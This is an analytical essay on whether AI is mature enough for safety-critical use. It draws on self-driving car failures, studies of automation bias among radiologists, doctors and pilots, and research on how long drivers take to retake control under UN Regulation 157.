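Cummings raises the most awkward argument against her own position in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025). She admits that nobody knew how common phantom braking was until self-driving cars were on the road, braking hard for obstacles that weren't there. She thinks it is probably impossible to mature such a system in simulation alone. Anyone who demands proof from the real setting before deployment may therefore be asking for something that only deployment can provide. She proposes building physical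 test ranges where developers can expose a system to difficult conditions under control. These would help, but a test range contains the difficulties its designers thought of, which makes it closer to a relevant environment than a realistic one. Gradual deployment, starting on a few streets with a safety driver on board, seems hard to avoid.

### What survives from 2021

Cummings's broadest claim about reasoning has not held up. In 2021 she wrote that devising alternative plans, even simple ones, was beyond machine learning "at least for the foreseeable future". On a Carnegie Council podcast the same year she went further, saying that a deep learning algorithm could never reason under uncertainty, however many layers it had. She maintains the claim in her 2025 paper but relies heavily on studies of GPT-4, a model from 2023. In one of them GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12 percent of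 attempts, and in another it diagnosed difficult eye conditions with average accuracies between 43 and 68 percent. Those results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, which score much higher than GPT-4 on tests of doctoral-level science.

It is much less clear that safety-critical machines can reason this way yet. A language model can spend minutes on a hard problem, but a car has to respond in a fraction of a second. Cummings found several reports in the federal crash database of self-driving cars that did not back up for a reversing truck and were hit, as in the Las Vegas shuttle accident. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes a worse case from San Francisco in late 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked but hit her, then dragged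 her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over to the kerb. It had no sensor that could detect her there. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would probably have guessed that she was under the car.

The TRL 6 rating is out of date for driverless taxis in the cities where they operate, and the established services could reasonably be rated TRL 9. But a readiness level applies to a technology in a particular use, and the same car would rate lower in a snowstorm on unfamiliar roads. In 2021 Cummings was judging cars that would have to work in all weather to reach a mass market. The industry overcame her objection partly by improving the technology and partly by limiting where and in what conditions the cars drive.

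In *What Autonomous Vehicle Failures Can Tell Us About Engineering Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) acknowledged that driverless commercial services operate in a handful of cities. Yet in February 2026 she wrote that no company operates a true self-driving car, because they all depend on remote operators who interpret the scene when a car can't or take control of it. This is partly a dispute over definitions, since a car that stops safely and then requests remote advice can still count as Level 4 on SAE's scale. She also says that claims of AI driving better than people must be false because all self-driving is human-assisted. That doesn't follow, since a taxi service with remote operators could have fewer crashes than ordinary drivers, although its record wouldn't show how the AI would perform without their help.

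A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 illustrates her point about dependence better than the definition does. The traffic lights failed, and a number of cars belonging to Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) reports that the remote operators seem to have been overwhelmed by so many sudden failures, and that Waymo halted its service for the day. A remote operator can easily help one car past a dead traffic light, but here many cars needed help at once, a problem that a demonstration with a few cars would not have revealed.

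This is why the claim about demonstrations has lasted best. For a demonstration, a company picks the place, the weather and the task, and it naturally picks ones that work. A test should look for failure, and somebody should decide beforehand what would count as failing. Cummings sorts crashes of self-driving cars in California into four types and says developers had foreseen only the two rarer ones, missed objects and bad planning. False detections and mistakes in response to other people's unexpected actions emerged on the road. (Her figures for false detections are shaky. They account for half of crashes in this analysis, while her 2025 paper implies about a fifth.)

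Cummings's position on generative AI, which produces text, images or plans, has hardened. A June 2025 slide in her *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* reads "Never in safety-critical systems". In her paper on weapons, she is less absolute and proposes a moratorium until researchers can predict when a model will hallucinate (make things up) and developers have real-world test facilities. In September 2026, she told Physics Today that she was still firmly against putting generative AI in charge of weapons or inside nuclear reactors.

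Part of her reason is that generative AI skipped the middle of the TRL scale, where engineers normally find out how a technology fails. Military drones had 30 years of development before their first deployment in 1995, whereas by her count generative AI went from a founding paper to a commercial product in six years, with no military development. Years are a crude measure, and hundreds of millions of users have since found many faults. But they found them mostly in office work, where she already puts generative AI at TRL 9, so their experience is only a rough guide to how a model would fail in a control room.

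### Different meanings of "mature"

People who disagree about AI's maturity are often measuring different things. An AI that looks for tumours in chest scans could be *capable on average*, with a better overall score than most radiologists, but not *reliable in rare cases*, because it misses one unusual kind of tumour nearly every time. It could do well on stored images from several hospitals without being *proven in the real setting*, where the scanners are older and the patients are different. It could also find the tumours in that setting but not be *usable by real operators*, because a tired doctor misreads its display.

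TRLs mainly rate how far a technology has been proven in its real setting. Human factors specialists have a companion scale, human readiness levels, which also has nine levels and rates how far developers have designed and tested a system for the people who will use it. The two ratings can differ a lot. For example, engineers could raise a cockpit warning system's TRL by showing that it works in flight, even if the only pilots in the tests had helped to design it. Its human readiness would stay low until ordinary crews had used it under ordinary pressure.

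Optimists tend to cite AI's average capability as evidence that it is mature, and driverless taxis let them cite proof from real-world use as well. Cummings mostly judges maturity by how well people understand a technology's failures. On the Carnegie Council podcast, she called drones mature because, after 30 years, people knew how they fail and how to prevent it. By that standard, an AI that outscores experts is immature while its failures keep surprising the people who built it. An optimist can accept this and reply that human doctors and drivers fail in surprising ways too.

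Sceptics disagree on a remedy. Carchidi, who writes on technology policy for the New Lines Institute, a think tank, wants models to come with guarantees of accuracy and consistency. He proposes that a US government working group consider "autonomy readiness levels" for AI that acts by itself in changing conditions. He also wants $1.5 billion over five years for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules. Cummings argued in 2021 that this combination would still be brittle because neither part can handle much uncertainty.

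### Capability and reliability measured separately

Until recently, both camps argued about reliability with little data. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, GAIA and a simulation of airline customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail, and asked the models how confident they were.

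Under one of their measures, a model can be reliable without being accurate. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. A model that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a model that always fails, because in both cases a user knows what to expect. A model that succeeds on half its attempts at every task scores 0, and one that succeeds on four out of five scores only 0.36.

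Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, even though accuracy on that test had risen steeply. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded.

The results on confidence matter most for an operator. Recent models are better calibrated, so answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct closer to 80 percent of the time. On GAIA, however, their confidence scores have not become noticeably better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. An operator with limited time needs that information to decide what to check.

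Rabanser and colleagues tested office and customer service tasks, and only 26 tasks remained in the airline set after they excluded those with known errors. They used a single software set-up for each set of tasks, and developers have since released stronger models. Another reason for caution is that a model with near-perfect accuracy is necessarily consistent. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time on every task, its consistency score is 0.96. Enough capability would therefore close this gap, but it would not make the remaining failures harmless or easy to foresee.

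Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) explain in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated conditions of use, and evidence for those conditions. In their hypothetical example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no single component has obviously broken down. An accuracy score for the language model alone would not reveal the problem.

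They also argue that evidence may no longer apply when a developer changes the model, its data or its tools. This is a problem for readiness levels, which engineers devised for hardware that stays the same for years. If one version of a model reaches TRL 9, the next does not automatically qualify, and some developers release new versions every few months. Even for driverless cars, which have the longest real-world record, there is no agreed test of how safe they are compared with human drivers, as Katie Driggs-Campbell of the University of Illinois (2026) points out.

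### Human oversight as the remedy

In 2021, Cummings was open to some AI in safety-critical work, but said it should not operate in safety-critical systems "without significant human oversight". She thought that demanding perfection could mean losing real benefits, and gave examples of imperfect AI that might be worth having, such as a robotic arm that helps a pilot with routine tasks or a slow shuttle in a protected area. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because someone reviews its work, but could be unacceptable if it works on its own.

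Oversight of this kind makes up for immature AI only if the operator knows when to doubt the AI, notices when it fails, and can step in before the failure does harm. Carchidi thinks that since about 2023 the organisations that adopt unreliable models have had to do much of the work of making them usable. Within those organisations, the operator often has to do this work.

Cummings's own research gives some reason to doubt that operators can supervise AI reliably. In a four-hour driving simulation she described to Physics Today, people's brain activity dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even when they were doing the driving. In her paper on weapons, she calls human supervision of generative AI untenable at the speed of weapon delivery, because false information would overload operators and make automation bias more likely. For the fastest work, then, she has given up on human supervision,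 her 2021 remedy. Supervision may still work for slower tasks, but operators learn to catch frequent failures, and the failures of an AI that is good on average are mostly rare ones.

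## Whether operators can trust an AI only as far as it deserves

Operators seldom see a good AI fail, so most of what they know about it comes from cases where it worked. That experience justifies trusting the AI in similar cases, but it is little evidence of how the AI will perform in different ones.

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite mistakes. *Misuse* is relying on automation that isn't good enough for the situation, and *disuse* is ignoring or switching off automation that would help.

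John Lee and Katrina See, who wrote about calibrated trust in 2004, treat trust as an attitude that may or may not lead someone to rely on the machine. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, summarises their three grounds for trust as what the machine does, how it works, and why it was built. An operator who knows only that a car's camera has worked so far has no reason to worry about fog, but knowing how cameras work would let them expect trouble before it happens. Knowledge of how the machine works is scarce when the machine relies on a learned model.

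Operators judge how far to trust an AI mainly by its track record. Kalluri cites research in which people matched their trust to a robot's observed reliability within about 20 interactions, though their accuracy depended on clear feedback. But an operator can learn almost nothing from 20 interactions about a failure that occurs once in several hundred.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose an AI is right in 99.9 percent of routine cases and 60 percent of unusual ones, and one case in a hundred is unusual. Over 10,000 cases it would perform like this:

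| | Routine | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Errors (rounded) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 60% | 99.5% |

This AI is 99.5 percent accurate overall, but it fails in two out of five unusual cases. Those cases make up one percent of the total and produce 80 percent of the errors. An operator who trusts the AI at its overall accuracy is therefore slightly too cautious in routine cases and far too trusting in unusual ones.

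Experience corrects this slowly. There is an 82 percent chance that none of the operator's first 20 cases is unusual, and on average the AI gets an unusual case wrong only once in every 250 cases overall. The operator also has to find out that the AI was wrong, which may take years if the error was a missed tumour.

Checking cases at random hardly helps. Even if every check exposed any error, an operator who checked a hundred random cases would find half an error on average, while one who checked the hundred unusual cases would find forty. To calibrate their trust, operators therefore need to recognise which cases are unusual.

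That recognition has to be quite accurate. Suppose the operator, working alone, gets 97 percent of routine cases right and 80 percent of unusual ones. Using human judgement only for the unusual cases would cut the errors from 50 to 30. But if the operator also mistakes some routine cases for unusual ones and overrides the AI, errors rise, because the AI is better at routine work. If this happens in more than about 7 percent of routine cases, the operator would make fewer errors by always following the AI.

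It can be reasonable to follow a good AI without checking every answer, at least if all errors are equally serious. In safety-critical work they often aren't, and an unusual case may well be the dangerous one.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They ask people how far they agree with statements about the AI, often on a scale from 1 to 7, or how often they think it is right. They measure reliance by watching behaviour, such as whether people follow the AI's advice, check it against other instruments, or change an answer they have already given.

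How often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they trust it appropriately. Someone who accepts 95 percent of its advice may be rejecting exactly the 5 percent that is wrong, or may be accepting nearly all of it whether it is right or wrong. Experimenters therefore plant errors in the advice and count separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. They also need to know what people would have done unaided, because a doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis might have reached the same diagnosis anyway.

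People can act very differently from how they say they would. In one cockpit study, every pilot who received a false alert calling for an engine shutdown shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced it to idle.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka found a similar gap among 80 undergraduates in a simple flight simulation. The students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map, which were on the same screen, never did, so they could always check the aid.

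The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Psychologists call the missed events *omission errors* and the wrongly followed instructions *commission errors*.

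Yet these students did not report much trust in the aid. It announced 94 percent of events, and 94 percent of its instructions were right, but the students estimated these figures at about 81 and 82 percent. Judged by a questionnaire alone, they would have seemed to trust it too little. Those who said the aid had relieved them of responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still raised the students' average score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), apparently an account of the same experiment, reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. They did so on the events the aid failed to announce, but not across all 100. Whether such an aid makes an aircraft safer depends on which events it misses.

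Operators can follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the other evidence, because they look and explain it away, or because they look without taking it in. They may then misremember what they saw. In simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An operator's sincere report of having checked is therefore weak evidence that the check was done well.

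### Planted errors in medicine

Medicine has supplied much of the recent evidence, because researchers can give doctors real scans and alter the AI's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists believed a new AI was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

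| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are large, but they don't measure the harm a real AI would do. The radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided, so some of each gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

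*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram readings made with and without a commercial AI. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71 percent of these cancers without the AI, but only 39 percent with it.

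False alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39 percent, up from 21 percent without the AI. This is probably because an experienced reader can examine a marked area and reject the mark, but has no reason to look again at an unmarked one.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane concludes from the eye-tracking data that the readers' visual search "contracted". The data support this only weakly. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on a new point about 6 percent less often (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47), while the share of cancers they found fell by almost half. Much of that drop may have come from how they judged what they saw. The experiment was also small, and the AI readings always came second, so the order may have played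 some part.

Other experiments have found weaker effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a study in Milan followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

Language models give doctors a written argument as well as an answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

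Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. That difference is averaged over six cases, and both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

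The trial compared good advice with bad and had no group without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites some evidence for this from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

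### Novices and experts

Experience protects against false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow an AI suggestion that made a mammogram look worse than it was. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar pattern among nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated healthy scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly flagged those scans. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

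Experience seems to protect operators much less when the AI misses something. The British readers in Taib's experiment had years of practice and still overlooked cancers they had found without AI. Kathleen Mosier's research on pilots suggests that experienced pilots are actually more prone to omission errors. Experience teaches radiologists why a harmless shadow can look like a tumour, which helps them reject false marks, but it may also accustom them to equipment that stays silent because nothing is wrong.

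The doctors who gain most from AI may be the least able to catch its mistakes, which creates an awkward trade-off for hospitals. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less-experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers from the models removed much of the benefit.

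### Trusting an AI before seeing its answer

Doctors in the medical experiments could judge each piece of advice before using it, but a driver who switches on an assistance feature has to decide in advance to let it act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team's AI could answer by itself unless the players had muted it. On others, the players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then chose a final answer.

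The players generally muted their AIs sensibly. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and these teams achieved 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73 percent of the muting decisions came later than they should have, sometimes after the AI had already lost points. Learning when to mute an AI this way is more dangerous in driving than in a quiz, because the AI's first mistake may be fatal.

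When players could see the suggestions, they more often relied on the AI too little than too much. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 percent of opportunities and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7 percent. Overreliance is evidently not inevitable among people who know their subject and get quick feedback.

Players did much worse when one AI repeated their own wrong answer, failing to adopt a correct alternative 64.5 percent of the time. An AI's agreement feels like confirmation even when it has made the same mistake as the person.

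A general language model raises a further problem, because one system does many jobs with different reliability. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task, so a good record on one did not predict how well it would do on the next. Yet for every 10 points higher that participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Similarly, an engineer who finds a model excellent at writing shift reports might trust it too much when it diagnoses a pump fault.

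People also corrected these beliefs slowly, moving about half as far as Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. Suppose a doctor expects an AI to be right 90 percent of the time, and believes this as firmly as if she had seen it get nine out of ten cases right. The AI then gets six out of ten right on a new kind of case. Bayes's rule in effect adds the two records, giving 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. If she moves only half that distance, she still expects 82.5 percent, although the AI got only 60 percent of the new cases right.

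### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

One obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, while the other two forms did not clearly improve accuracy.

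Spitzer and colleagues found that when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent for those who saw the plain diagnosis. These figures give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors notice and correct the model's errors.

The doctors who saw reasoning also got slightly better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the advantage was not significant when they kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong.

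The ranked list had the worst effect on overreliance, although doctors commonly use such lists to keep an open mind. When the diagnosis at the top was wrong, they followed it between 63 and 80 percent of the time. (GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the form, so these percentages rest on few cases.)

An explanation probably helps most when it points to evidence the operator can check. In the quiz tournaments, players were 12 percent more likely to abandon a wrong answer if the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Pesapane warns that a heat map on a scan shows where the AI found something suspicious but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

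There is better evidence for showing users how confident the AI is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 72 doctors with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a confidence score averaged from three other kinds of language model. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

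The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light seems more likely to have helped, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which cases to doubt. A larger uncertainty is whether the result would hold for errors that researchers didn't plant. Other models may easily spot a mistake inserted into a sound answer, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and then the light would be green despite the error. The method that Qazi and colleagues tested also requires several extra model runs for every case.

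A model's confidence in its own answer is a poorer signal. The Radiological Society of North America reports that Dratsch has suggested showing doctors the probability of each output. In the quiz tournaments, however, when players and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying the correct answer. That fits what Rabanser and colleagues found about models' confidence on general tasks.

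### Deciding first, training and accountability

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's, and calls this the cheapest protection available. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The quiz players seldom overrelied on the AI, but every team answered first, so there was no comparison group and the order may not be the reason. The players were also reluctant to drop their own wrong answers, which suggests that people become attached to an answer once they have given it. A hospital that bought an AI to save reading time would also save less of it.

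Faster work may leave no time for two judgements. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes an experiment in which people identified objects in road scenes, either checking what the AI had marked or judging first and reconsidering if the AI disagreed. People working unaided made errors in about 15 percent of cases when they had six or eight seconds, and 20 percent when they had five.

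Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with two-person crews and taught some of them about automation bias. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because people can learn to check each instruction when it appears. To catch what the aid fails to announce, they would have to keep watching everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

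The 2025 trial in Pakistan shows that 20 hours of general AI training is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice. All the doctors had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

Another common suggestion is to make people accountable, but imposing accountability did little in the cockpit experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this afterwards, so it may only mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Making operators answerable for the AI's mistakes may therefore change who gets blamed without changing how closely they check its output.

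Showing operators how their own AI fails seems more promising than a general warning because it could teach them which cases are unusual, but researchers have tested this less directly. The quiz players saw their AIs' mistakes as they played, and their error rate fell from 28 to 18 percent over successive rounds, though they may also have been getting used to the game. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they disagree with the AI, which after a year would show where the AI goes wrong on their own patients. The record would leave out errors that both the radiologist and the AI missed, and a model update could make it outdated.

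Developers can also change what the AI shows. Taib and colleagues think vendors should set their systems to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark but may overlook an unmarked tumour. But readers take longer on cases with more marks. In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Too many false marks could also lead readers to ignore the system altogether.

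### What volunteers cannot show

Skitka's students took part for course credit after two short practice sessions, and missing a gauge put no one in danger. Professionals know what a plausible reading looks like and have strong reasons to check. The students' error rates are therefore not a good estimate for airline crews.

Professionals don't necessarily do better than volunteers. An hour in a laboratory can't reproduce how someone's attention changes over five years with a system that almost always works. Studies of volunteers can show that a bias exists and help researchers test explanations for it, but they can't show how strong it is in a trained operator who follows formal procedures, works with colleagues and could lose a licence.

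Experiments with real doctors solve only part of this problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks, not from live consultations. A doctor reading a written case cannot question the patient and does not have other patients waiting.

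The rarity of failure is the hardest condition to reproduce in experiments. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the trials in medicine used wrong advice in up to half of cases. An AI that is right 99.5 percent of the time fails once in 200 cases, so each operator would have to work through about 2,400 cases to meet 12 natural failures. Planting errors makes the research practical, but operators who meet frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

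## Whether a person can take back control in time

A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can usually spend another minute on it. When the automation in a car or an aircraft fails, the operator may have only seconds to work out what is happening and respond, often after a long time with little to do. The partner and backup views differ most over whether people can do this reliably.

### From the alarm to safe control

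When control passes to the operator, he or she has to

1. notice the request, or the failure if no request comes,
2. look at the road or the instruments,
3. understand the situation,
4. decide what to do,
5. act, and
6. stabilise the vehicle.

People don't always understand what is happening before they act. A driver can grab the wheel almost by reflex, within a second or so of an alarm, and only then begin to work out why it sounded.

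Researchers usually measure take-over time up to the driver's first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled experiments that timed drivers until they braked, steered or pressed a button. A simulator records that moment precisely, but the time doesn't show whether the action was a good one. A driver who swerves around a stopped lorry into the path of another car can still have a short take-over time.

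Drivers take much longer to steady the vehicle than to take back the controls. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to stabilise their steering.

### What operators miss while the machine works

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the classic experiment on being out of the loop. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. They worked at one of five levels of control, from deciding everything themselves to watching the program decide. After the program failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions.

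People under full automation could still report the basic facts, but they had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. If so, telling operators to watch the screen won't solve the problem, because they can see everything on it without working out what it means.

A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), divided a control task more finely. People gained most when a computer carried out their decisions, but they recovered worse when it failed, having been removed from that part of the job.

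In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees in each experiment from lowest to highest and correlated the ranks with performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It also went with less awareness of the situation (−0.29).

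The harm seemed most likely once a machine chose actions as well as analysing information. An AI that steers a car both chooses actions and carries them out.

The benefit in routine work is better established than the harm after a failure, because only about half of the experiments measured what happened when people returned to manual control. The correlations show only the direction of the effect, so a designer can't use them to predict how many seconds of delay an extra degree of automation will add. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting behaviour in complex systems also apply here, though more to a nuclear control room than to a driver on a motorway, whose task is closer to what the experiments simulate.

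### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The range is so wide partly because the experiments used different tasks and time limits. One of the fastest results came from people who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and most people given a minute will use some of it. Takeover time therefore reflects how quickly drivers think they need to act as well as how quickly they can.

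Comparisons within the same experiment give a better idea of what slows people down:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Having had their eyes closed | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something without holding a device | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
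| Receiving a request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| A request with sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better supported and easy to explain, since a driver has to put the device down before using that hand.

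The effect of practice suggests that drivers take longer to regain control on the road than laboratory averages indicate. People who had taken over once in an experiment were a second faster the next time, but a driver's first real emergency may come after months of uneventful trips. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Some people may respond more slowly in a simulator because nothing can hurt them, but they also know that researchers are probably about to test them, which may make them faster.

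Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a lecture on their results, that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Suppose drivers take 2.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds and a long tail of slow responses (a log-normal distribution). Then about one driver in 15 would take more than 5 seconds, one in 70 more than 7, and one in 600 more than 10. If a million cars each handed over control once a day, about 1,700 drivers a day would still not have taken over after ten seconds.

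Martens and Zhang also stressed that they had studied how long people take to regain control, not how well they do it. Later writers sometimes miss this. Liang (2025) credits the meta-analysis with finding that drivers who get more warning take over more slowly but perform better. The finding about performance comes from an earlier, much smaller review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite. It is still plausible, because extra time lets a driver check the mirrors before changing lanes.

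At 110 km/h a car covers about 30.6 metres a second. The last column of this table adds 58 metres for hard braking on a dry road, which slows the car at 8 metres per second squared.

| Time before the driver acts | Distance covered | Distance to a complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (average) | 82 metres | about 140 metres |
| 3.6 seconds (average when holding a device) | 110 metres | about 170 metres |
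| 7 seconds | 214 metres | about 270 metres |
| 10 seconds | 306 metres | about 360 metres |

Even an average driver would need about 140 metres to stop. If fog hides everything more than 100 metres away, a driver who begins to respond only when a stopped car appears will hit it. The driver has to slow down before the car is visible, which requires knowing that the fog also impairs the automation's sensors.

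### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and continues driving. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop with its hazard lights on. Except in a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre.

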